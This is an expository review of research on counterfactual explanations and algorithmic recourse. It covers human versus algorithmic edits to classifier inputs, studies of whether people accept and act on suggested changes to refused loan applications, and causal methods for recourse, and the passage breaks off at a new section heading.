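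Caglayan and colleagues studied 154,783 people whose first loan request on a lending platform failed. Only 18% tried again, on average 77 days later. Investors were more likely to fund a repeat request if the borrower had a higher credit score or income or asked for a smaller loan, and less likely if the borrower offered higher interest. Yet the people who reapplied were, if anything, the ones willing to pay more interest. The study mainly compares people who reapplied with people who gave up, so its results do not show how each borrower's request changed or whether the change helped. The researchers also could not see whether people who left the platform borrowed elsewhere.

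Refused applicants who reapplied had better credit scores than those who did not, and women were 3.6 percentage points less likely than men to try again after a first failure. Plečko and colleagues' methods can correct for such differences by giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely reapply, but only if recorded features explain who reapplies. The correction fails if borrowers reapply for reasons the platform does not record, such as hearing about a promotion or finding a guarantor.

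## How do people edit a text or image to change its label?

People make larger edits to images than most algorithms do, but their edits to film reviews are about the same size as an algorithm's. Researchers ask people to change an input until it belongs in another class, then compare their edits with an algorithm's. Unlike records of borrowers over time, these edits are deliberate and easy to collect, but our loan applicant cannot change her income by editing a number.

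### Misread digits and doodles

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 computer science students to edit 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. For each image, students saw the network's label and the correct one, such as 3 and 5, and used a digital pen and eraser to help the network label it correctly. Half could make any changes they liked, and the other half were told to make the smallest changes needed. In a pilot, five more people edited 30 misread doodles of things such as helicopters and pizzas.

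The researchers ran four algorithms on the same images. One, which they call Min-Edit, is the search by Wachter and colleagues. CEM-PN and VLK also look for small changes, but they penalise images that look unlike the training data, and VLK pulls the image towards typical examples of the desired class. Revise searches a compressed representation of the images and redraws the whole picture from it. The study measured the size of an edit in two ways:

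L1 = sum over pixels of |change|

L2 = square root of the sum over pixels of change²

People changed the digits more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did, measured by either L1 or L2. Revise made larger changes than people by L1 and about equal ones by L2. Students told to make the smallest changes edited less than the others, but still more than the algorithms that aim for small changes.

People also changed meaningful parts of the picture. For example, when the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, they drew rotor blades. Three of the algorithms made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels, and Revise failed to produce an image.

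Delaney and colleagues averaged the students' edits to each image before measuring them, so the individual edits were probably larger by L2 than the reported figures. For example, if two students each darken a different pixel by 1, each edit has an L1 and L2 of 1. Their average darkens both pixels by 0.5, so its L1 is still 1 but its L2 is only 0.71. Larger edits would strengthen the contrast with the three algorithms but make the tie with Revise doubtful.

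The network's confidence was also higher for the images that people had edited. The table gives the average over repeated runs, each with random parts of the network switched off.

| Who made the edit | Digits | Doodles |
|---|---|---|
| People, averaged | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 |

In the network's representation, people's edits were closer to typical examples of the correct class than any algorithm's were. But Revise and VLK both scored better on a test of whether an image has close neighbours in the data.

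Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations based on typical examples, but nobody in the study compared or rated explanations. The students may have made large edits because they could not tell when the label would change, which gave them good reason to go well past that point even when told to change as little as possible. The tool showed them the network's original label but, as far as the paper describes, not how their changes affected its output. The algorithms could check the network at every step and stop as soon as the label changed. The images also did show the digit the students were aiming for, so the natural way to help was to draw that digit more clearly.

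### Film reviews

An algorithm can't change a word by 1%, as it can a pixel. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) built a program that changes a text classifier's label by replacing words. MiCE uses a second neural network, the editor, to fill gaps in a text.

To prepare the editor, MiCE hides the words that most affect the classifier's output, puts a label such as "positive" in front of the text, and trains the editor to restore the missing words. The editor learns in this way which words go with which label. MiCE then edits a positive review as follows:

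1. Put the label "negative" in front of the review.
2. Hide some of the most influential words, up to 55% of the text.
3. Have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways, and run the classifier on each version.
4. Search for the smallest share of hidden words that is enough to flip the label.
5. If nothing works, start again from the three most promising versions, for up to three rounds.

Ross and colleagues measure the size of an edit as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of words in the original.

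| Task | Edits that flipped the prediction | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17% |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99% | 26% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 92% | 33% |

Preparing the editor mainly makes the edits smaller. Without that step, MiCE still flipped the labels of 99.5% of the film reviews, but it changed 36% of the words.

Ross and colleagues compared their automatic editing method, MiCE, with people, using film reviews that earlier researchers had rewritten to express the opposite opinion. They kept the 76 reviews for which the human rewrite also changed the classifier's label. People had changed 15% of the words on average, and MiCE changed 18%. Although the edits were similar in size, MiCE altered only about 30% of the original words that people had altered.

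One reason is that the rewriters had to change the review's real opinion, while MiCE only had to change the classifier's output. In one case, MiCE changed little more than the score at the end of a review, from 7/10 to 4/10. The classifier then labelled the review negative, although the text was still full of praise. In 902 reviews that MiCE had edited by 5% or less, Ross and colleagues found that numerical ratings were among the words it removed or inserted most disproportionately. This could show a developer that the classifier relies too much on ratings. A person asked to write a negative review would be more likely to rewrite the praise.

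MiCE stops at the first version that flips the label, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of its edit might have been enough. The similar sizes of human and MiCE edits therefore don't show that people came close to the smallest edit that would work.

### Fake hotel reviews

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people change a classifier's output. Their two classifiers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with accuracies of 88% and 90%. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants could not rely on their own judgement of what makes a review look fake.

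The 173 participants, in seven groups, first guessed how the classifier had labelled a review. They then had three minutes to lower the classifier's confidence by editing the review, and they saw its response to each change within seconds. They could rephrase the review but could not alter the experience it described. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "we", but could not add that the staff were unfriendly.

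For two of every three reviews, most groups also saw highlights on the words that an explanation method scored as important. The third review had no highlights, to test what people had learned. One classifier was linear, so the highlights came from its own weights. The other was BERT, a neural network, for which some groups saw highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients and others saw highlights from the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT. One of the latter groups also got a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

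| Classifier and help given | Correct guesses | Reviews flipped with help | Reviews flipped without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no explanation | 53% | 8% | 15% |
| Linear, its own weights | 55% | 37% | 16% |
| BERT, no explanation | 57% | 15% | 12% |
| BERT, LIME | 56% | 14% | 8% |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 57% | 24% | 14% |
| BERT, weights of the imitation | 61% | 32% | 21% |
| BERT, those weights and the word list | 56% | 41% | 32% |

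In the rows marked "no explanation", the column headed "with help" covers the reviews for which other groups had highlights.

People followed the highlights whether or not they were useful. Depending on the method and the type of edit, 43% to 67% of first edits and 32% to 49% of all edits fell on the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with about 20% if people had chosen words at random. The group shown LIME's highlights was the most likely to start with a highlighted word, but it flipped no more reviews than the group with no explanation. Edits to highlighted words lowered the classifier's confidence more than other edits, but those based on LIME contributed less to the drop than those based on Integrated Gradients or the imitation's weights.

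When the help was gone, only the group that had seen the word list had a clear advantage. The share of reviews it flipped was about 19 percentage points higher than in the BERT group with no explanation (95% confidence interval 11 to 27). Arora and colleagues also report a significant lasting benefit from the linear classifier's weights, which lowered its confidence by a further 3 points, but the interval in their table runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, so that difference could be chance. The word list probably helped more because people could apply it to any review, while highlights concern only the review on the screen.

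None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the classifier's label, although the group with the word list was the best at changing the output. People can evidently learn that certain words lower a score without knowing how the classifier scores the whole review, and someone who only wants a different decision may not need to know more.

Explanations have improved people's predictions in other settings. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that people predicted a language model's answers to altered questions more accurately after seeing its explanation of its original answer. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

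Lowering a classifier's score can also defeat the classifier's purpose. *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for people whose comments a classifier labels toxic. The tool highlights words, suggests replacements and updates the score as they type. It was very effective at helping people lower the score, but human raters could find the resulting comments more toxic than comments people had edited without the tool.

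### Language models editing their own inputs

A language model can classify a text and also write an edit meant to change its answer. Researchers test the edit by giving the new text to the same model in a fresh conversation. On simple tasks, larger models usually write edits that change their answers, but these are rarely the smallest edits that would work.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on six datasets. On single sentences from film reviews, at least 84% of rewrites by each of six models changed the model's answer, though the successful edits altered 42% to 76% of the text. On school mathematics problems, no more than 13% of any model's rewrites produced the intended answer. In one example, a model had to revise a problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would be 25 instead of 16. It changed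 a starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 when given the new problem.

The results depend on whether the rewrites are tested in a fresh conversation. When the earlier exchange was still in the model's context, between 17% and 86% of the mathematics rewrites seemed to work. One model went from 0% in a fresh conversation to 86%, apparently because its context included the answer it was supposed to give.

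To find out whether an edit is the smallest possible, researchers need to know how the model would answer every nearby input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this feasible by using only two to four features per case. They had seven models predict incomes, house prices and heart disease for every combination of feature values, so they could look up the nearest case with the other answer. Their distance measure divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and takes the average. They then calculated how far each successful edit overshot:

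excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest case that flips the answer

The results below are for OpenAI's o3. The three figures in the lower rows are for income, house prices and heart disease.

| | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that flipped the answer | 100% | About 40% |
| Excess distance of those edits | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
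| Edits that were the smallest possible | 4%, 0%, 0% | 26%, 24%, 18% |

When o3 wasn't told how small a change to make, it often made an extreme one. When it had to edit a house's details so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change, it usually changed too little to alter its prediction. The other models showed the same trade-off between changing the prediction and keeping the edit small, and none found the smallest change that worked more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

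The models may have failed because they did not try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of written reasoning by a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found that it often treated the classifier as a system other than itself. Explicit instructions to predict its own response raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Difficulty with the arithmetic cannot explain o3's failures, because o3 always identified the nearest of four cases in a separate test.

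Larger models are much better at making edits that flip the answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) compared ten models from two families in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. On film reviews, the share of edits that flipped the answer rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. The largest Llama model changed about 12% of the text and the largest Qwen model about 22%. About half of their changes fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the label.

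Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the important words first and then change only those words. This usually produced smaller edits that matched people's markings better. In their results, the flip rate was higher than with a plain request in 11 of 20 settings, although they say that listing the words first made the edits less likely to flip the answer. The rate fell for all the Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters.

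The models in these three studies date from spring 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, although Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. In practice, a program can run the model on the edited text and let it try again, so the model does not have to predict its own response to an edit. *iFlip* (2026) gives a language model repeated feedback on its edits in this way, and reports a better balance between flipping the label and keeping changes small than three existing methods.

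### What carries over to decisions about people

The size of people's edits is weak evidence of how much they would change in their own lives. The students in Delaney and colleagues' study typically edited 50 digits in about 20 minutes, or 24 seconds each, and a large edit took little more effort than a small one. Our applicant would find it harder to raise her income by 25 than by 5, and she has to do it indirectly, by finding better-paid work or more hours.

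A loan applicant would also know less than the people in these experiments. The students knew what a 5 looks like, but she may not know what a typical approved applicant looks like. Arora and colleagues' participants made an average of 7.5 edits to each review and saw the result every time. The loan applicant might wait months between attempts and learn only that the lender had refused her again.

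People's readiness to follow highlights is more likely to carry over to real decisions, such as loan applications. If a lender's explanation emphasises an applicant's debt, she may start by paying it off, even though that alone will not get her approved. Participants who followed LIME's highlights lost a few minutes at most, but she could spend a year on repayments, so she might question the advice more carefully than someone editing a hotel review.

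The experiments apply most directly to decisions about text that people have written themselves. When a platform removes a comment, its author can rewrite it at once and doesn't have to change anything else to get a different decision. Wright and colleagues surveyed 100 American social media users. Among those who had had a post removed, 36% said that automated systems often or always gave them feedback, compared with 52% for human moderators.

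## Do people accept and act on the changes they are offered?

People say they are more willing to make small changes than large ones, but they don't find small changes more convincing as explanations, and they disagree about which changes are easy. In most studies, participants rated explanations, chose between hypothetical options or said what they would do, so hardly any of this evidence comes from watching people act.

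Even studies of this kind are uncommon. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* cites a survey in which only 21% of studies tested a method on users, and 7% compared methods this way.

### Ratings

Ratings are the least direct evidence of how people behave. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 167 people recruited online judged 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about whether mushrooms were poisonous, how obese people were and whether patients had heart disease. Participants answered five questions about each explanation, such as whether it was plausible and whether it was satisfying. The answers were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

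They compared this score with seven automatic ones, including distance and the number of features changed. Across all 85 explanations, six of the seven had almost no correlation with it (between -0.1 and 0.1). The seventh, the trust score, measures how much closer the suggested profile is to cases in the desired class than to cases in any other. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's ratings.

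The correlations also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, the quality score was lower when the explanation changed more features or moved further from the original case, with significant correlations between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, several automatic scores correlated positively with people's ratings. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

The paper concludes that people preferred smaller changes for mushrooms, but they may have preferred larger ones. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper does not say whether the researchers reversed it before calculating the correlations. The published averages suggest they did not. Understandability has the lowest average of the five questions, 1.87, and on a reversed scale that would mean people found most of the explanations hard to understand. The overall correlation is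 weak either way.

The study could also have missed moderate correlations. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.5. Distance is also supposed to represent effort, which hardly applies here, since mushrooms can't act on an explanation and participants didn't have to imagine changing anything about themselves.

Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, wrote a questionnaire that asks about action more directly. Its seven questions ask whether the information:

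- is clear
- helps the person understand the reasons for the decision
- is relevant to her circumstances
- is socially appropriate
- lets her correct misunderstandings about her situation
- lets her identify at least one feasible action
- lets her break an action into steps

They tested it on explanations of loan decisions and of predictions that an employee would resign. Some explanations showed a typical case from the data, some gave the nearest counterfactual, and some were "directives", which recommend specific actions for reaching the counterfactual. The 165 participants were crowd workers, people paid to do short tasks online. One group picked the more actionable explanation from each pair they saw, and the other filled in the questionnaire.

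The first group preferred directives to counterfactuals, and counterfactuals to typical cases. The difference between directives and counterfactuals was less clear in the questionnaire. Directives scored higher for breaking an action into steps, but the two did not differ significantly on whether people could identify a feasible action. One participant assumed that most people already know how to improve a credit score. Singh and colleagues stress that they measured perceived actionability, and that further studies are needed to show how well it predicts what people do.

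### Do people understand the target?

A person who misunderstands a suggestion may make the wrong change. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), tested whether people understand a range of values better than a single target. For example, an applicant might learn that a lender would have approved their loan at an income of $854, or at any income from $412 to $1,013. The 252 participants saw either single targets or ranges, shown as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines.

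Participants then answered 12 questions about which change would be most likely to get a loan approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which small change could turn an approval back into a rejection. People who saw ranges got an average of 9.2 right, compared with 5.5 for those who saw single targets. The people who saw ranges were also more confident and more satisfied. Using number lines instead of sentences had no significant effect on the number of correct answers, but people with number lines finished in about 6 minutes, compared with about 8 for people with sentences.

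Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because readers can check whether a new application falls inside a range, but with a single target they have to guess about every other profile. Real applicants have the same problem, though, since few will have an income of exactly $854. Of the 125 people shown single targets, 45 said they judged applications by how close they were to the target. This could mislead our loan applicant, because the lender would still reject her with an income of 39 and a debt of 11, which are very close to 40 and 10.

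### Choosing between two options

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* reports two studies in which people chose between suggested changes to a refused loan application. The applications had five features: income, credit score, type of employment, education and loan amount.

In the first study, 20 crowd workers each saw 20 pairs of fixes. They chose the fix that was closer to the applicant's current situation 63.81% of the time, and the fix that changed fewer features 69.51% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that distance is a poor measure of what people want.

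However, the researchers had made the choice difficult by selecting pairs in which one fix was closer by ordinary distance and the other was closer by a weighted distance, based on their own view of how hard each feature is to change. The 63.81% applies only to such pairs, and people may choose the nearer fix much more often when both measures favour it. Ordinary distance predicted people's choices better than the weighted distance, which matched only about 36% of them.

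Participants' comments suggest that one set of weights did badly because people differ in which features they would rather change. When ranking the features by this preference, one person put the loan amount first and another put it last. GAM Coach's users were also divided over the loan amount.

The second study therefore estimated separate weights for each person. It recruited 43 people, many through a university's mailing lists and participants' own contacts, and 41 completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first interview, they chose one fix from each of 25 pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how hard each person found each feature to change. In the second, they chose from up to 15 new pairs, in which one fix was closer by ordinary distance and the other by the person's own weights.

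People chose the fix favoured by their own weights 80.2% of the time. Of the 41 participants, 31 did so at least 70% of the time, and only two more often chose the fix favoured by ordinary distance. This is good evidence that the weights captured something stable about each person, because the researchers had estimated them from earlier choices. But preferring one fix to another does not mean that someone would carry it out.

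The researchers also looked for the largest change each person would accept. If someone preferred raising their income from $5,000 to $5,500 over asking for a smaller loan, the interviewer increased the income target step by step until they switched or rejected both options. Everyone had a limit, as almost anyone would if the target kept rising. One person's reason was that they could not realistically earn over 20% more without changing jobs.

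Another test compared exact targets, such as an income of $5,257.29, with rounded ones, such as $5,500. People chose each type about half the time, although the rounded target could require a larger change. Some chose with long-term benefits in mind, such as a better credit score. Ranking suggestions by distance counts every extra unit of change as a drawback, although some changes are worth making regardless of the classifier's decision.

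The researchers combined limits and weights in a model they call Acceptability & Weighted Proximity (AWP). It first discards any fix that exceeds one of the person's limits, then predicts that she will choose the closest remaining fix by her own weights. It was right in 27 of the cases they tested (84.4%), but there were only 32 cases. If these were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also developed the model from the same interviews they tested it on, and acknowledge that it may fit them too closely.

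Limits on how features can change may be more practical than weights for how hard each change would be, because people can simply state their limits. In *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024), people used a loan program built on DiCE that let them set either limits or weights. They preferred setting limits and found it less demanding.

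### Would people carry out the plan?

Tominaga and colleagues asked people directly whether they would follow a plan. They recruited 362 workers in Japan who had no loans and were interested in borrowing to buy a car. Participants submitted their own details on 16 features, such as education, job title, working hours and English test score. Two weeks later, they learned that an imaginary lender had rejected them, and they saw five plans for getting approved. One plan changed as few features as possible, one had the smallest distance from the participant's own details, and the researchers picked the other three at random from plans that met their conditions.

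Participants rated each plan from 1 ("strongly no") to 7 ("strongly yes") on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the rejection, which the paper calls acceptance, and on whether they would carry it out. The researchers removed 72 ratings of plans that included a change the participant said was impossible, and analysed the remaining 1,738.

Neither distance nor the number of features changed was related to acceptance. Both were related to willingness to act, which was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, then levelled off. Willingness was low overall, averaging about 2.6, between "no" and "slightly no".

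People's comments show why the answers to the two questions differed. One participant, told to work from home for two to four hours a day instead of up to two, wrote "Almost same" and gave the plan the lowest score as an explanation. Another gave the highest score to a plan with ten changes, including a rise from ordinary employee to company president. That participant found the plan a convincing reason for being turned down, but this doesn't mean they intended to follow it. People found small changes more appealing to act on. One participant said of longer hours, "I'd do it in a heartbeat".

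The people who doubted the small changes were right, because the imaginary lender rejected everyone for requesting too large a loan for their income, and income was not among the 16 features. The researchers made each plan by comparing the participant with people who earned at least a third more and listing the other differences. No plan would have changed the decision by itself, and no one was rejected over an extra hour or two of working from home. A real counterfactual can involve a small change because the applicant is close to the threshold, and she might find it more convincing if the lender explained that.

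The study is therefore weak evidence that people would reject small changes from a real classifier. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* overstates the study's findings when it cites them as showing that people rated small changes poorly. Small changes did no worse than large ones as explanations, and people were more willing to make them.

Very few plans contained a change that someone called impossible, yet most people had little intention of following them. Most recourse methods can remove impossible changes from a search, but this still leaves many changes that a person could make and won't.

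### Planning a second application

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) came closer to studying behaviour by giving people a task. Crowd workers acted as career counsellors for students whom an employer had turned down for internships. Each student had up to five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor could choose up to four courses over the next three semesters, and each course added one star.

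The counsellor aimed to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was short of money and might be evicted. A successful plan earned the participant 5 cents if it took two semesters and 1 cent if it took three. The program that produced the explanations had no information about the course timetable. The courses it suggested fitted into two semesters on some timetables but took three on others, even though a different choice of courses would have worked in two.

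The researchers ran three experiments, analysing results from 100, 100 and 102 people. Each experiment compared one kind of explanation with a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the reasons given in an American credit refusal. The alternatives to the list were a single counterfactual, a bar chart of how important each skill was, and a pair of counterfactuals. In each cell below, the first figure is for the alternative and the second is for the ranked list.

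| Alternative to the ranked list | Successful plans | Semesters, when the advice fitted the timetable | Semesters, when it did not | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

A single counterfactual led to no more successful plans than the ranked list. When its advice did not fit the timetable, the counterfactual also delayed the student by almost half a semester. Most participants chose the courses it named. With the list, they more often noticed that the most important skill was not available soon enough and chose courses in the next skill on the list.

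Plans succeeded clearly more often when people were given two counterfactuals than when they were given the list. If only one of the counterfactuals fitted into two semesters, people generally found it, and their successful plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for the list. If neither fitted, nearly everyone given counterfactuals took three semesters, and some thought a delay was unavoidable. The list led to faster plans in that case, but the semester figures cover only successful plans, and more of the plans made with the list failed.

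The ranked list also had an unusual advantage because it came from the classifier's true weights, every skill on it helped, and each course added exactly one star. Real lists of reasons are often less useful, as Cheon and colleagues found when they tested lists based on SHAP. The experiments show that good reasons can be as useful as a counterfactual, but not that the reasons lenders give are good enough.

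About three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative to the ranked list in every experiment, including the first two, where it did no better overall. They liked seeing exact numbers in the counterfactuals. People can prefer an explanation that leads them to a slower plan, so ratings and stated preferences need careful interpretation.

It is also the best evidence so far that people act on the changes they are offered, and that they may follow them too closely. But the participants were deciding how an invented student would spend time. They chose courses with a click, and a bad plan cost them a few cents.

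### Is distance a poor guide?

Distance, the size of the suggested change, is a poor predictor of whether an explanation will seem reasonable, but researchers minimise it mostly because they assume that small changes are easier to make. The results from Tominaga and colleagues support that assumption more than the paper suggests. People were most willing to act on the plans with the smallest distances, which are the ones that a method minimising distance would return.

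The levelling off matters more when researchers compare methods. Some plans in the study changed 10 to 12 of the 16 features, and people who already think ten changes are too many may not care about two more. If a benchmark ranks one method above another because its suggestions are slightly closer to a person's current features, that difference may not make anyone more likely to act.

Distance is a reasonable default for a lender that knows nothing about the applicant's preferences. In the pairs of fixes described above, ordinary distance matched people's choices better than weights that researchers chose by judging which changes are hard. Only weights estimated from each person's own choices did much better, and those weights are also used to calculate a distance. The evidence is mainly against treating every feature as equally hard to change for everyone.

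Nearby counterfactuals may also be easier to learn from. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from ones chosen to be plausible.

Imaginary situations probably make distance look less important than it is. Agreeing to a doctorate in an imaginary situation takes no more effort than agreeing to a short course, even though a real doctorate takes years. People are also likely to overstate their willingness to act when they don't have to follow through. But someone who badly needs a loan might accept a change that a crowd worker would dismiss.

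The samples also limit the conclusions. The studies of choices between fixes involved 20 and 41 people. Tominaga and colleagues had a larger sample, but it came from one country, and the study covered only one kind of loan. Their study is still the best test of willingness, because participants saw plans based on their own lives.

### What real borrowers do

None of these studies followed people after a real refusal. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, say that earlier work does not clearly connect the information in explanations to what users do. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems and listed 60 actions that the participants said they would take, such as calling a pharmacist or asking for more information. Some of these were only changes of mind, as when one doctor said they would trust a system more after learning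 which variables it used. The participants were also professionals who use such systems to make decisions about others, so their needs may differ from a loan applicant's.

The closest field evidence comes from an experiment on credit scores, reported in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021). Among more than 400,000 Americans with student loans, a randomly chosen group received messages saying they could look up their FICO score, which many American lenders use to judge borrowers. The messages reduced late payments and raised people's scores, though the average effects were small. In a survey of some of the borrowers, those who received the messages were less likely to overestimate their score.

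In this experiment, unlike in the recourse studies, the researchers measured what people did with their own money and chose at random who got the messages, so they could attribute the difference to the messages. But it did not test recourse, because the borrowers had not just been refused a loan and the messages did not list changes that would reverse a particular decision. Most borrowers also already know they should pay on time. The experiment shows that personal information about credit can change behaviour a little, but it does not show whether our applicant would cut her debt from 15 to 10 because a lender told her to.

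The Renrendai records showed that many refused applicants never reapply. A study that counts only people who reapply would therefore miss anyone who worked on the suggested change and gave up, or who got a loan elsewhere.

A lender that already uses recourse advice could test whether it changes what people do by giving it to a random half of the applicants it refuses and sending the rest an ordinary notice. The lender would need to track both groups, including those who don't reapply, and record changes in their incomes, debts and other features. If debts fell by the same amount in both groups, the advice to cut debt had no effect, even if applicants thought it was sensible.

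## Does making the suggested change bring the other decision?

Making the suggested change does not reliably bring the other decision. An applicant may do exactly what an explanation suggests and be refused again because her action also changed other features, the lender retrained its classifier, other applicants improved too, or her circumstances changed while she was working on it. She may also be approved without becoming any more likely to repay, which gives the lender a reason to change its classifier.

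Running the current classifier on the suggested values does not reveal any of these problems. The evidence about them comes from mathematical proofs and simulations. Even the studies that start from real credit data simulate how people respond, so their success rates do not estimate how often real advice works.

### Features are not actions

People can increase their income by changing jobs, getting a raise or working more hours, and each affects their other features differently. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands to twice his years in his current job, and approves totals of at least 50. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has been in his job for three years scores 46, so the counterfactual explanation is that he would have been approved with an income of 44,000.

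| What he does | Income | Years in job | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 3 | 46 | Reject |
| Takes a new job at the suggested income | 44 | 0 | 44 | Reject |
| Stays a year and gets a smaller raise | 42 | 4 | 50 | Approve |

The new job leaves him worse off than doing nothing, as in the earlier case from Barocas and colleagues. They also point out that someone who stays in their current job can get the other decision with a smaller raise than the explanation suggests. In this case, half the suggested raise is enough. He may not know that length of employment matters, because the explanation mentions only income.

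The causal method that Karimi and colleagues proposed in *Algorithmic Recourse* deals with part of this problem. It uses structural equations, which are formulas for how each feature depends on other features and on unmeasured influences. In their earlier example, savings equal 30% of salary plus an amount that differs between people. The method predicts the effect of the applicant's raise from $75,000 to $85,000 in three steps:

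1. Work out the unmeasured part of her $25,000 in savings: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set her salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate her savings, keeping the unmeasured part the same: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The computer repeats this for different actions and chooses the smallest one that gets her approved. It counts only the change she makes deliberately, since the extra savings follow from the raise. When each change is divided by its feature's range, the raise is about half as large as the $5,000 increase in savings that an ordinary counterfactual search recommends.

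In a German credit dataset, an ordinary search recommended that a 32-year-old man wait six years. The causal method recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less, changes that would also shorten the loan by two months. This took 42% less effort by the same measure. Across 50 rejected people, ordinary recommendations took on average 39% more effort than causal ones when the classifier was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. But Karimi and colleagues estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data and then treated them as true, so the savings in effort depend on those fits.

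Changing one feature can also affect others in ways that cancel the benefit. For example, moving a rice paddy uphill could fail to improve the yield because the air gets about 1°C cooler for every 100 metres climbed. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features in an ordinary counterfactual is in general guaranteed to succeed only if those features influence no others.

Their method still does not fully handle the new job. It treats each action as a change to one feature, whose effects then spread to other features, but a new job changes income and length of employment at the same time. They leave such actions to later work.

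### How much causal knowledge is enough?

Causal recourse depends on knowing the equations that describe how a person's features affect one another. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that without these equations, no amount of observational or experimental data can guarantee that a recommendation will work, unless the features a person acts on influence no others.

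As with the randomly assigned budgeting course, the reason is that an experiment gives totals, not the effect on each person. If half of all people have low debt with or without a raise, the raise might change nobody's debt, or it might make everyone with low debt borrow more and everyone with high debt pay it off. Before-and-after records of the same people could show which happened, provided that nothing else about them had changed.

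They offer two ways to manage without the true equations. One averages over many plausible equations and recommends an action only if:

average predicted score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the predictions

A larger γ widens the safety margin. The other method estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action cannot influence. It avoids assumptions about the form of the equations, but its estimate applies to a group rather than one person. Both methods need a correct diagram of which features influence which, and both assume that no unmeasured factor influences several features at once.

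The table shows results for a simulated loan dataset with seven features. A recommendation counts as valid if it leads to approval under the equations that generated the data, and the cost is a percentage of the features' ranges.

| Equations used for the advice | Valid, linear classifier | Cost | Valid, neural network | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 11.0 |
| Straight-line fit | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 11.0 |
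| Flexible curve | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 11.1 |
| Average over many equations | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 11.7 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 12.0 |

The straight-line fit recommended changes of about the right size, but four out of five failed with the linear classifier. This is probably because the successful change that takes the least effort puts a person exactly on the threshold, so even a small error in the equations can leave them just short. Averaging over many equations fixed this with 14% more effort than the true equations required, and the group method needed 50% more. With a neural network as the classifier, far fewer changes failed and the extra effort was much smaller.

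### Approval without improvement

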